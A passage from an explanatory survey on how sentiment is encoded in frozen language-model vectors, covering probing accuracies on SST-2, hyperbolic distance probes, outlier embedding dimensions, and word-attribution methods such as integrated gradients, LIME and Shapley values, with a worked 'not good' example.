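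The logistic regression figures come from two papers. *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018) averaged ELMo's word vectors. *SCD* (2022), which proposes a way to improve sentence vectors, includes the ordinary frozen CLS vectors of BERT and RoBERTa for comparison.

| Source | Encoder | Frozen vectors | Classifier | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
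| Peters, Ruder and Smith | ELMo | all layers, word by word | network with attention | 91.8% |
| Peters, Ruder and Smith | BERT-base | all layers, word by word | network with attention | 93.0% |
| *Evaluation of sentence embeddings* | ELMo | average, top layer | logistic regression | 84.4% |
| *Evaluation of sentence embeddings* | ELMo | average, all layers | logistic regression | 85.1% |
| *Evaluation of sentence embeddings* | ELMo, more training text | average, all layers | logistic regression | 86.8% |
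| *SCD* | BERT | CLS vector | logistic regression | 86.5% |
| *SCD* | RoBERTa | CLS vector | logistic regression | 86.7% |
| Hewitt and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | average, layer 7 | linear softmax | 87.7% (validation) |

With a linear classifier, the three encoders perform almost equally well. ELMo's results vary by more than two points depending on the choice of layers and training text, which is more than the gap between its best result and those of BERT and RoBERTa. The CLS vector gives better results than Devlin and colleagues' warning about it suggests. Self-attention evidently mixes information from the words into that position too.

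The figures in bits don't establish the ranking either. The best layers of ELMo and RoBERTa each add 0.18 bits to their own model's layer 0, but the starting points differ. ELMo builds its layer 0 from letters, while RoBERTa's consists of vectors for word pieces. Hewitt and colleagues report the remaining uncertainty at each layer only for RoBERTa, so the equal gains don't show that the two models' totals are equal.

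The contextual layers of all three encoders contain usable information about sentiment without fine-tuning. In ELMo and RoBERTa, they give a clear but moderate gain over the model's own context-free layer. The best layer is the first LSTM layer in ELMo, a middle layer in RoBERTa and one near the top in BERT. RoBERTa's lead over BERT after fine-tuning may come from how well the whole network adapts to the task, and nothing here shows that the lead was already present in its frozen vectors.

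### Llama models

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of experiment on Llama 3, Meta's family of text-generating models, using versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They tried twelve classifiers and six ways of reducing a sentence's vectors to one, including the average, the last token's vector, and the average, maximum and minimum of each dimension joined end to end. Their best accuracy on the SST-2 test sentences was 94.5% with the 1-billion-parameter model, 95.9% with the 3-billion and 96.1% with the 8-billion.

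These frozen vectors are much better than those of the older encoders. Plain logistic regression on the 8-billion-parameter model's vectors reached the 96.1%, about as good as fine-tuned RoBERTa. The margin over the older linear probes is somewhat inflated, because each figure is the best of many combinations that the researchers compared on the test sentences, and because the joined vector gives the classifier three times as many numbers. Di Palma and colleagues list a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at only 90.4%, far below the scores in the RoBERTa paper, so their comparison with RoBERTa is weak evidence.

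They conclude that polarity is easiest to detect in the middle layers. The results for the last token's vector support this, with the best SST-2 scores at layers 8, 13 and 14. The results for the joined vector are less clear, since the largest model did best at layer 3, with layer 14 classifying only one fewer sentence correctly. A model that reads from left to right has to carry the sentiment of early words forward to the last token, which may take several layers, while a vector that draws on every position can include that sentiment from where it first appears.

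Unlike ELMo or BERT, a Llama model can also be prompted to classify sentiment. Di Palma and colleagues instructed the smallest model, without giving it examples, to answer 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. It was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the probe on its vectors. The gap was smaller for the largest model, at 93.4% compared with 96.1%. The small model's vectors evidently contained much sentiment information that its answers did not reflect.

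## Sentiment as distance in the embedding space

A linear probe scores each word by its position along a single direction. Some researchers instead measure whether each word's vector is closer to a reference point for positive sentiment or to one for negative sentiment. This gives a map of the sentence, which is easier to picture than a list of weights. Distance also allows comparisons that need no labels, such as listing the words closest to a given word. In BERT and RoBERTa, though, raw distances depend heavily on a few dimensions that have little to do with meaning.

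### The Poincaré probe

In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a distance probe for BERT-base, designed first for grammar, where the words of a sentence form a tree. The number of branches in a tree can grow exponentially with depth, but the volume of a ball in ordinary (Euclidean) space grows only as a power of its radius, so deep trees soon become crowded. In hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, volume also grows exponentially. The case for using hyperbolic space is weaker for sentiment, which is much less like a tree. Chen and colleagues treat the two reference points as its top level and arrange the words around them by strength.

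The probe begins with a linear map $P$, which shrinks the BERT vector $h_i$ of word $i$ from 768 numbers to $k$ numbers, $v_i = Ph_i$. In the grammar experiments $k$ was 64. A second step moves the result into the Poincaré ball, the set of points less than 1 from the centre:

$$p_i = \tanh(\lVert v_i\rVert)\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

This keeps the direction of $v_i$ and squeezes its length below 1. Another linear map, $Q$, then uses a hyperbolic version of matrix multiplication to move each word to its final position $q_i$ inside the ball. In theory $Q$ is redundant, since multiplying $h_i$ by the single matrix $QP$ and then squeezing gives the same position. Chen and colleagues kept it mainly because it made training numerically more stable.

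The ball has its own distance. Written out in full, the distance between two points $x$ and $y$ is

$$d(x,y)=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1+\frac{2\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right).$$

The denominator shrinks towards zero near the edge, so a step of the same size covers a greater distance there. Moving from the centre to a radius of 0.09 covers a distance of 0.18, while moving from 0.90 to 0.99 covers 2.35, thirteen times as much.

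Finally, the probe has a positive reference point $c_{\text{pos}}$ and a negative one $c_{\text{neg}}$. A sentence's score for each class is the sum of its words' distances from the *opposite* point:

$$s_{\text{pos}}=\sum_i d(q_i,c_{\text{neg}}),\qquad s_{\text{neg}}=\sum_i d(q_i,c_{\text{pos}}).$$

Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities, which depend only on the difference $s_{\text{pos}}-s_{\text{neg}}$. Each word adds $d(q_i,c_{\text{neg}})-d(q_i,c_{\text{pos}})$ to this difference, so a word equally far from both points adds nothing. If three words add 1.5, −0.2 and −0.4, the difference is 0.9 and the probability of "positive" is 71%.

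Training adjusts the maps and, in one version, the reference points, using labels for whole sentences but none for individual words. With $k=64$, the two maps have about 53,000 adjustable values, compared with 1,538 in the linear probe on RoBERTa, so a baseline matters even more here.

### Accuracy on Movie Review

Chen and colleagues trained the probe on 8,528 sentences from Movie Review and tested it on 1,067. For comparison, they trained a version that uses ordinary Euclidean distance. They also ran both versions with the reference points fixed in advance on opposite sides of the centre.

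| Vectors | Reference points | Euclidean | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, layer 9 | trained | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| BERT-base, layer 9 | fixed | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| BERT-base, layer 10 | trained | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| BERT-base, layer 10 | fixed | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| GloVe | – | 75.9% | 76.7% |

Both versions scored 48.4%, about the same as guessing, on vectors that record only word order, so the probes can't do the task without information about the words themselves. They can learn much of the task from static vectors, however, and BERT adds about 8 points over GloVe.

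Some of the differences between the columns could be due to chance. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ sentences has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the layer 9 accuracies of 84.9% and 81.7% on 1,067 sentences, that is 1.1 and 1.2 percentage points. If the two measurements were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and the observed difference of 3.2 points (34 sentences) would be right at the usual threshold of about two standard errors. But the versions were tested on the same sentences and probably share many mistakes, which makes the comparison more precise, so the layer 9 difference is likely to be real. With fixed points the difference is 5.8 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences of 0.7 points at layer 10 and 0.8 points for GloVe are small enough to be explained by chance.

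The choice of layer also exaggerates the curved version's advantage. When each version is tested at its better layer, the curved one scores 84.9% and the other 83.5%, a difference of 15 sentences, which is less than one standard error.

Chen and colleagues take the result with fixed points as a strong sign that BERT encodes sentiment in some special geometric way, but there are other possible explanations. The fixed points are 2 apart in the Euclidean version and 4 apart in the ball, by each space's own measure, and these distances limit how much a word can add to the total. Squeezing vectors into the ball is also a non-linear step, which the Euclidean version lacks. When Chen and colleagues added a non-linear step to a Euclidean probe for grammar, its score for recovering the links between words rose from 79.9 to between 84.0 and 84.5, level with the Poincaré probe's 83.7. Curvature was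 therefore not necessary for a high score. The non-linear Euclidean probes also scored three to four points higher than the Poincaré probe on ELMo's context-free layer, where there is no sentence structure to find, so the Poincaré probe was less likely to learn the task by itself. The paper does not test a non-linear Euclidean probe on sentiment.

### The most positive and most negative words

Chen and colleagues also ranked words by the difference between their distances to the two points. These are the first seven words at each end:

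| Version | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | latch, horne, testify, birth, opened, landau, cultivation | worthless, useless, frustrated, fee, inadequate, rejected, equipped |
| Poincaré | funky, lively, connects, merry, documented, vivid, dazzling | inactive, stifled, dissatisfied, discarded, insignificant, insufficient, erratic |

The Poincaré word list looks far more sensible than the Euclidean one, which places "useful" among the most negative words, close to "useless", and includes "hostages", "kidnapping" and several surnames among the hundred most positive. The Euclidean version still labels more than 80% of sentences correctly.

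The two facts are compatible because the ranking shows only the extremes of a vocabulary of many thousands of words, while accuracy depends mostly on common words. A word that occurs in one or two training sentences can end up almost anywhere in the ranking without affecting the probe's accuracy. An actor's surname may rank as highly positive because the few reviews that mention him were positive. BERT's vectors also depend on context, and the paper doesn't explain how it got one position per word. If the researchers ran each word through BERT on its own, the ranking is based on inputs quite unlike the sentences they used to train the probe.

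The lists differ enormously, but with trained reference points the accuracies differ by only 3.2 points at layer 9 and 0.7 at layer 10. This suggests that how sensible a list looks is only loosely connected to accuracy. A strange list is therefore poor evidence that a classifier works badly, and a sensible list is no better as evidence that it works well. A program that only adds up word scores would produce a sensible list and still get "not terrible" wrong.

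### Moving words by changing the sentence

To see how context affects position, Chen and colleagues wrote short sentences and plotted their words. The words in "This is a good movie" lay nearer the positive point, and those in "This is a truly awesome movie" lay nearer still. Changing "good" to "bad" moved all the words towards the negative point, and so did changing "a good movie" to "not a good movie", even though "good" was still there.

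A learned list of word scores could not do that, so the vectors must contain some effect of the negation. But the plots don't show the polarity of individual words, although the paper describes them that way, because "movie" has no polarity and still moved along with the rest. Slack and colleagues had already found that a single word's vector in BERT predicts the sentiment of the whole sentence fairly well. A probe that adds up distances over all words can use this by shifting every word slightly toward the sentence's class.

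Chen and colleagues concluded that BERT fails at double negation because the probe misplaced one sentence, "I do not mean that movie is not good". This is weak evidence. The right answer is unclear, because a person who says this denies having called the film bad, which is less than calling it good. The error may also come from the probe, which perhaps saw few double negations among its 8,528 training sentences. And a single error is compatible with very good performance, since a classifier that is right about 95% of such sentences still has a one in twenty chance of getting the first one wrong.

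The probe's correct answers are no stronger as evidence. It was right about "How can they possibly make a movie like that", which contains no negative word, but a random guess would be right half the time. Even three correct answers out of three would be consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a true accuracy as low as 37%. Other examples in the paper come from real reviews. In a sentence about traditional filmmaking, the Poincaré probe detected that "but" introduces praise, while the Euclidean probe leaned slightly negative. Both got "An uplifting drama...what Antwone Fisher isn't, however, is original" wrong, and Chen and colleagues suspect the name in the title caused the error. Such cases help in deciding what to test, but measuring how often a model gets negation wrong takes hundreds of sentences.

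### Comparing a word's neighbours before and after training

Distances can also show what training on sentiment does to a set of vectors. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019), in *Embedding Comparator*, describe a program that compares two embedding spaces word by word. For each word $w$ it finds the $k$ nearest words in the first space, $N_1(w)$, and in the second, $N_2(w)$, and computes the overlap

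$$J(w)=\frac{|N_1(w)\cap N_2(w)|}{|N_1(w)\cup N_2(w)|}.$$

The default for $k$ is 50. If 25 of a word's 50 neighbours stay the same, the two sets together contain 75 different words, so the overlap is one third. Because the measure depends only on which words are neighbours, it can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions without aligning them first.

A researcher working with Boggust and colleagues used the program on an LSTM classifier for film reviews. The classifier started with static fastText word vectors and adjusted them while training on a limited set of labelled reviews. Training changed the neighbours of "bore" from words like "carrying" and "containing" to "boredom", "boring" and "dull". The number 7 moved closer to positive adjectives, because reviewers score films out of ten. "Vietnam", "Europe" and "cinematographer" hardly changed.

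"Redeeming" went from a positive sense, making up for faults, to a negative one. Boggust and colleagues think this happened because reviewers write "no redeeming qualities". "Generous" also became more negative, and when the researcher checked the training reviews, they found people writing that two stars was being generous. These changes help the classifier with reviews like the ones it was trained on, but they turn ordinary words of praise into cues for bad reviews.

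Because these vectors are static, the example doesn't carry over directly to BERT, where a researcher would first have to choose which sentences to take each word from, or average over many of them. Choosing examples is already difficult with static vectors. Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings, and 11 of them compared the neighbours of particular words. Many worried that their choice of words was unprincipled, and some that colleagues would see it as cherry-picking. The program reduces this problem by scoring the whole vocabulary and showing the words that changed most and least. It doesn't show whether a classifier's answers depend on those changes.

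### Describing a vector with named concepts

Neighbours give a rough idea of what a vector represents. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, turn the same idea into a full description. They take a list of concepts, in their case the names of Wikipedia categories, and run each name through the encoder to get a vector $\hat c_j$. They then replace the vector $l$ of any text with the list of its similarities to the concepts:

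$$\big(\mathrm{sim}(l,\hat c_1),\ \mathrm{sim}(l,\hat c_2),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{sim}(l,\hat c_n)\big).$$

For a sentence about the search for life on Mars, the highest entries were "life in space" and "hypothetical life forms". The method can also reveal differences between models. Given the text "FC Barcelona", a RoBERTa-based sentence encoder ranked "teams" first, while a BERT-based one ranked "government of Spain" first. Simhi and Markovitch confirmed this difference in the original vectors. The BERT-based model placed "FC Barcelona" closer to "politics in Spain" than to an American football team, while the RoBERTa-based model did the opposite.

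The researchers also tested whether people can use the descriptions. Three graduate students saw only the top three concepts for a document and chose between two topics. Their majority choice matched the output of a classifier trained on the original vectors in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of classifier. In most of these tests, the researchers picked ten documents that one classifier had labelled correctly and ten that it had labelled incorrectly. A person who always named the true topic would have matched that classifier only half the time, so the students did learn something about the model from the concepts, and not just about the text. The percentages are rough because they are based on about 20 documents per dataset.

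Simhi and Markovitch tested the method only on topics because, they write, their concepts don't include the ones that sentiment analysis needs. The concepts come from Wikipedia categories, which cover subjects such as viruses and sports teams but not qualities such as tedium.

In *SensePOLAR*, Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) used scales between opposites instead, such as "unpleasant" to "pleasant". They took 1,763 pairs of opposite word senses from the dictionary database WordNet, ran WordNet's example sentences through BERT, and subtracted one sense's vector from the other's to get a direction for each scale. Then they rewrote BERT's vectors as positions on all the scales. For a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, the scales that best separated positive from negative reviews included sensible ones, such as unpleasant/pleasant and tasteless/tasteful, but also endemic/cosmopolitan, which has no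 obvious link to sentiment. On the dull/sharp scale, "sharp" went with *negative* reviews.

Accuracy on SST-2 was 91.40% with the rewritten vectors and 91.51% with the originals, a difference of one sentence if the test used the 872 validation sentences. This close match is weak evidence for the scales because it was nearly guaranteed. With 1,763 scales for 768 dimensions, the rewriting normally loses no information, and the same would be true of 1,763 scales chosen at random. Simhi and Markovitch make this point with an imaginary method that names every dimension after a random English word. Classifiers would agree perfectly before and after, even though the names would be meaningless. A small survey by Engler and colleagues provides better evidence. The scale that the method ranked first for a word was among those the participants chose about 87% of the time, against 50% for a random choice.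 However, the method placed "doctor" strongly on the "guilty" side of innocent/guilty. Engler and colleagues suspect that this is because guilty doctors are written about more than innocent ones.

### A few dimensions dominate the distances

Most of these comparisons use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

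Cosine similarity adds up one term per dimension, so one very large dimension can outweigh the rest. For example, if the second number in the vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ stood for sentiment, the vectors would have opposite sentiments but a cosine similarity of 0.98.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the same few dimensions hold the largest or smallest value in most word vectors. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran thousands of sentences from SST-2 and Quora questions through both models. In BERT-base, dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of all word vectors. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 held the largest value in every vector, and dimension 77 held the smallest in 88.2%.

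Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine similarity between random pairs of words from Wikipedia text. In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions supplied 88% of the total. In the last layer of RoBERTa, two of the 768 supplied 92%. No dimension of GloVe's static vectors supplied much more than a tenth. When they deleted the largest dimension from BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so which words counted as close to each other had depended almost entirely on that dimension.

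Luo and colleagues traced the large values to the part of the input that encodes a word's position in the sentence, rather than its meaning. A RoBERTa that they trained without position information had no dimensions with such large values, but it was also a far worse language model, so the difference may have another cause. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the large dimensions respond to full stops and to the first position in the input. They also set dimensions to zero one at a time and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT than in the other models.

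Luo and colleagues set the large dimensions to zero and trained linear sentiment classifiers on the averaged vectors. Accuracy on SST-2 barely changed, going from 85.9% to 85.4% for BERT and from 88.4% to 88.7% for RoBERTa. The same change raised BERT's correlation from 0.59 to 0.63 on a standard test of whether cosine similarity matches people's judgments of how alike two sentences are. A trained classifier can learn to ignore a dimension it doesn't need, which cosine similarity can't do.

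The objection therefore applies more to some methods than to others. The Poincaré probe measures distances only after a trained map, which can shrink the large dimensions, but nothing shrinks them when nearest neighbours or clusters are found in the raw vectors. These dimensions may be part of the reason Xue and colleagues found that clusters in RoBERTa's lower layers barely matched sentiment. A simple remedy is to subtract each dimension's average and divide by its standard deviation before comparing vectors. With this correction, Timkey and van Schijndel found that similarities agreed better with human judgments in nearly all layers, and that the last layers, which had looked poor, were about as good as the middle ones.

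Newer models also have dimensions with unusually large values, but how large varies widely. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small text-generating model, reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B stay below about 40. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that in the last layer of many modern models, such dimensions push predictions towards frequent words. This is useful for generating text, but it is another reason two vectors may be close without being similar in sentiment.

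### Close vectors that perform differently

Removing a few large dimensions does not make distance a reliable guide to what vectors contain. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, represented each sentence in three ways: as the average of its word vectors, the CLS vector and the vector of one random token. They measured the cosine similarity between these versions, then trained linear probes on each version for the 216 tasks of the FlashHolmes benchmark. If closeness meant shared content, probes trained on versions that were close together should have had similar scores.

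In RoBERTa, the average vector and the CLS vector were close, but their mean scores on grammar tasks were 0.72 and 0.44. In Electra, a relative of BERT that learns to spot replaced words, the two vectors were almost at right angles but scored similarly, at 0.82 and 0.77.

The benchmark includes one task on the sentiment of sentences:

| Model | Average and CLS vector | Score, average | Score, CLS |
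|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | close | 0.234 | 0.082 |
| Electra | almost at right angles | 0.269 | 0.061 |
| DeBERTa | almost at right angles | 0.163 | 0.184 |

The angle is uninformative here too. DeBERTa, another descendant of BERT, and Electra both have nearly unrelated vectors, but DeBERTa's scores are similar and Electra's are very different. The scores come from a single task and are low throughout, and the study uses multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the results are weak evidence of how well the original encoders represent sentiment.

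This can happen because two vectors may agree in almost every respect but differ in the small component that separates praise from criticism, or share that component and differ in everything else. Nastase and Merlo found a case of the second kind in Electra. They trained a network to recognise the phrase structure of sentences from CLS vectors alone. It scored 0.96 on those vectors and 0.97 on averaged vectors, which it had never seen and which point in an almost unrelated direction.

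## Measuring how much each word contributes to a prediction

Attribution methods score each word in an input by how much it contributed to one of a trained classifier's predictions, whereas probes and distance maps show what an encoder's vectors contain. In most attribution methods, a positive score means the word pushed the output towards a given class, and a negative score means it pushed the output away from that class.

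Different methods can give the same word very different scores for the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to a BERT classifier and an SST-2 sentence that contains the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier treats certain names as a sign of a good film couldn't tell from these scores whether it does.

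### Removing or masking a word

The most direct method is to take a word out and run the classifier again. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for the sentence $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, the word's score is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

The output can be the probability of the positive class or the raw score (the logit) that the classifier turns into a probability. The method needs only the sentence and a classifier, and it takes $n+1$ runs for a sentence of $n$ words.

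If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for the classifier to make a fully confident prediction, removing one of them changes nothing. Both words then get a score of zero, although together they determine the prediction.

It is also unclear what should replace the word. Deleting it often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so researchers may insert a mask symbol or the token for unknown words instead. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) averages over words that could fill the gap. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone alters the input and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. The mask symbol appears throughout BERT's pretraining but not in ordinary fine-tuning, so it is doubtful whether a fine-tuned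 BERT classifier satisfies the second condition.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods need access to the network's weights. They compute how fast the output changes as each number in a word's input vector changes, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. One backward pass computes these gradients for every word, but BERT-base produces 768 numbers per word, which the researcher has to reduce to one score. The length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm) is never negative. Averaging the vector's components gives a signed score, as does taking its dot product with the word's input vector, a method known as gradient times input.

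A gradient describes only very small changes. When a classifier is almost certain, its output hardly responds to small changes in any word, and even a decisive word can have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with this by starting from a baseline input $b$ that stands for missing information and adding up the gradients on a straight line from there to the real input:

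$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at, say, 100 points. The scores of all the words add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, a property called completeness. For text, the paper suggests a baseline of all-zero vectors, but no word has that vector, and the points along the line don't correspond to any text.

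### LIME and SHAP

LIME replaces the classifier with a simpler model that imitates it near one sentence. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it makes many copies of the sentence with random words missing, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model $g$ by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad g(z')=w\cdot z'.$$

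Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which of the original words $z$ still contains. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME returns the fitted weights $w$ for a limited number of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. One of the words that influenced its predictions was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. It occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers also point out that if a classifier is far from linear even near the sentence being explained, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully there.

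SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words of a sentence one at a time, in every possible order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. A sentence of 20 words has about a million subsets, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a particular set of weights, as *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) explains. For a copy that keeps $m$ of the $n$ words, the weight is

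$$\pi=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{m}\,m\,(n-m)}.$$

It is infinite for the full sentence and the empty one, so the linear model has to match the classifier exactly on those two.

SHAP also requires choosing how to fill in the words treated as "absent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes between using reference values regardless of the remaining words and using values that fit those words. The two methods give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, but the words in a sentence depend on one another.

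### A worked example: "not good"

A toy classifier might add 2 to its score when "good" is present and subtract 3 when "good" and "not" are both present. Its score is then $f = 2g-3gn$, where $g$ and $n$ are 1 when "good" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise. The probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-f})$.

| Input | Score | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.50 |
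| good | 2 | 0.88 |
| not | 0 | 0.50 |
| not good | −1 | 0.27 |

Removing "good" from "not good" raises the probability of positive sentiment from 0.27 to 0.50, so the removal method treats "good" as a negative word. Removing "not" instead raises the probability to 0.88. Measured in scores rather than probabilities, "good" contributes $-1-0=-1$ and "not" contributes $-1-2=-3$.

Shapley values give a different result. Adding "good" first changes the score by +2, and adding it after "not" changes the score by −1. The average is +0.5, so "good" is now mildly positive. For "not", the corresponding changes are 0 and −3, which average −1.5.

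| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one word | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from the empty input | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Shapley values | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| LIME, all four inputs weighted equally | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| LIME, empty input ignored | −1 | −3 | −4 |

LIME can give either answer, depending on how much weight it puts on the input farthest from the original. Integrated gradients can give different scores for two formulas that agree on every possible sentence. Changing the formula to $2g-3gn^2$ leaves the outputs for the four inputs in the first table unchanged, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. But the scores become +1 for "good" and −2 for "not", because the method also uses values of $g$ and $n$ between 0 and 1, which no sentence can produce.

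The value of −1 for "good" is right if the aim is to predict how this sentence's score would change without the word. It is wrong as a description of what the classifier has learned about "good", because the word adds 2 whenever "not" is absent. The Shapley value of 0.5 is no better as a description, because adding "good" doesn't change the score by 0.5 for any input.

The −3 belongs to the pair, and a list with one number per word cannot show it separately. The removal method counts the full −3 in each word's score, so its scores add up to −4, although the actual difference from the empty input is −1. Shapley values split the −3 equally between the two words. In *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) instead measure interactions between words directly, in networks that include BERT and ELMo.

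Here, "good" gets a negative mark because the classifier handles negation correctly. A classifier that had wrongly learned "good" as a negative word would produce the same mark, so the mark alone doesn't show an error. Running each classifier on "good" without "not" would distinguish the two.

The methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and others that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. In *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which examines BERT classifiers for detecting dementia in speech transcripts, integrated gradients and SHAP sometimes gave the same word opposite signs. As the toy classifier shows, such a conflict can arise even when both methods calculate correctly.

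### Measuring word information with noise

The methods above relate words to the final output. *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much information about each word remains at each layer, on a scale that allows comparisons between layers and between networks. The method adds random noise to a word's input vector and measures how much can be added before the layer's own vectors change. If adding a lot of noise to "it" doesn't change the layer's vectors, the network has discarded most of the information about that word by that layer.

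Let $s=\Phi(x)$ be the layer's hidden state (its vectors for the sentence), and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the noise on word $i$. The method finds the noise levels that minimise

$$L(\sigma)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma_i+\frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\lVert\Phi(x+\varepsilon)-s\rVert^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $K$ is the number of dimensions in a word's vector, $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards noise and the second penalises its effect on the layer.

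A simple case shows what this measures. Suppose that each word is a single number and the layer computes a weighted sum, $s=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$. The best noise level is then

$$\sigma_i=\frac{\sigma_S\sqrt{\lambda/2}}{|w_i|},$$

so a word with ten times the weight tolerates a tenth of the noise. Ranking the words by the size of their gradients would give the same order. The difference appears when comparing layers. Doubling all the weights doubles the gradients, but it also doubles $\sigma_S$ and so leaves the noise levels unchanged. This answers Guan and colleagues' main objection to gradients, which is that a layer can look important just because its parameters are large.

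The measure was applied to four networks trained on SST-2. In one sentence, BERT discarded "to" and "it" in its early layers and "enough" near its last layer, and kept "charm" and "memorable". An LSTM lost "memorable". But the LSTM started from random word vectors, so the comparison reflects pretraining as much as the type of network. A word can also remain in the hidden state without affecting the predicted class. Across 100 sentences, the words that BERT retained most included "film" and "comedy", which express no opinion.

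### How DeepNLPVis extends the measure

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, adapted the measure for DeepNLPVis, an interactive program for examining classifiers. DeepNLPVis adds the noise to the word's vector at a chosen layer $\ell$, written $h^{(\ell)}(w_i)$, and runs the remaining layers $\phi$ to see how the prediction changes:

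$$\Delta s_i=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\!\left[\frac{\phi\big(h^{(\ell)}(w_i)+\varepsilon\big)-s}{\sigma_s}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the prediction score, which for SST-2 is the probability of the positive class, and $\sigma_s$ is its standard deviation. The size of $\Delta s_i$ is the word's contribution at that layer, and its sign determines the word's polarity. DeepNLPVis marks a word as negative if disturbing it raises the positive score, and as positive if disturbing it lowers the score. It treats words with changes between −0.02 and 0.02 as irrelevant to either class. Li and colleagues tested seven datasets and found that the best value for this margin usually grew with text length. A margin of 0.02 suits texts that average fewer than 300 characters.

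If noise acts like removal, this rule marks "good" in "not good" as negative. This happens in one of Li and colleagues' examples, where "good" becomes negative at layer 6 after its vector takes in information from "n't".

But adding noise with an average of zero to a word is not the same as removing it. Where the score changes linearly, upward and downward disturbances cancel, so $\Delta s_i$ is zero however important the word is. Where the score curves, the sign of $\Delta s_i$ can be misleading. Suppose a classifier has a logit of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, and noise on a word raises the logit by 2 half of the time and lowers it by 2 the other half. The average probability falls to 0.74, so the rule marks the word as positive. The rule also marks a word that counts against the positive class as positive, because noise on it produces the same two shifts. In a deep network, strong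 noise may destroy a word's information and so come closer to removal, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

To find words that matter across a whole collection of texts, DeepNLPVis combines contribution with frequency:

$$\text{Importance}(w)=\log\big(\mathrm{tf}(w)+1\big)\times\text{Contribution}(w),$$

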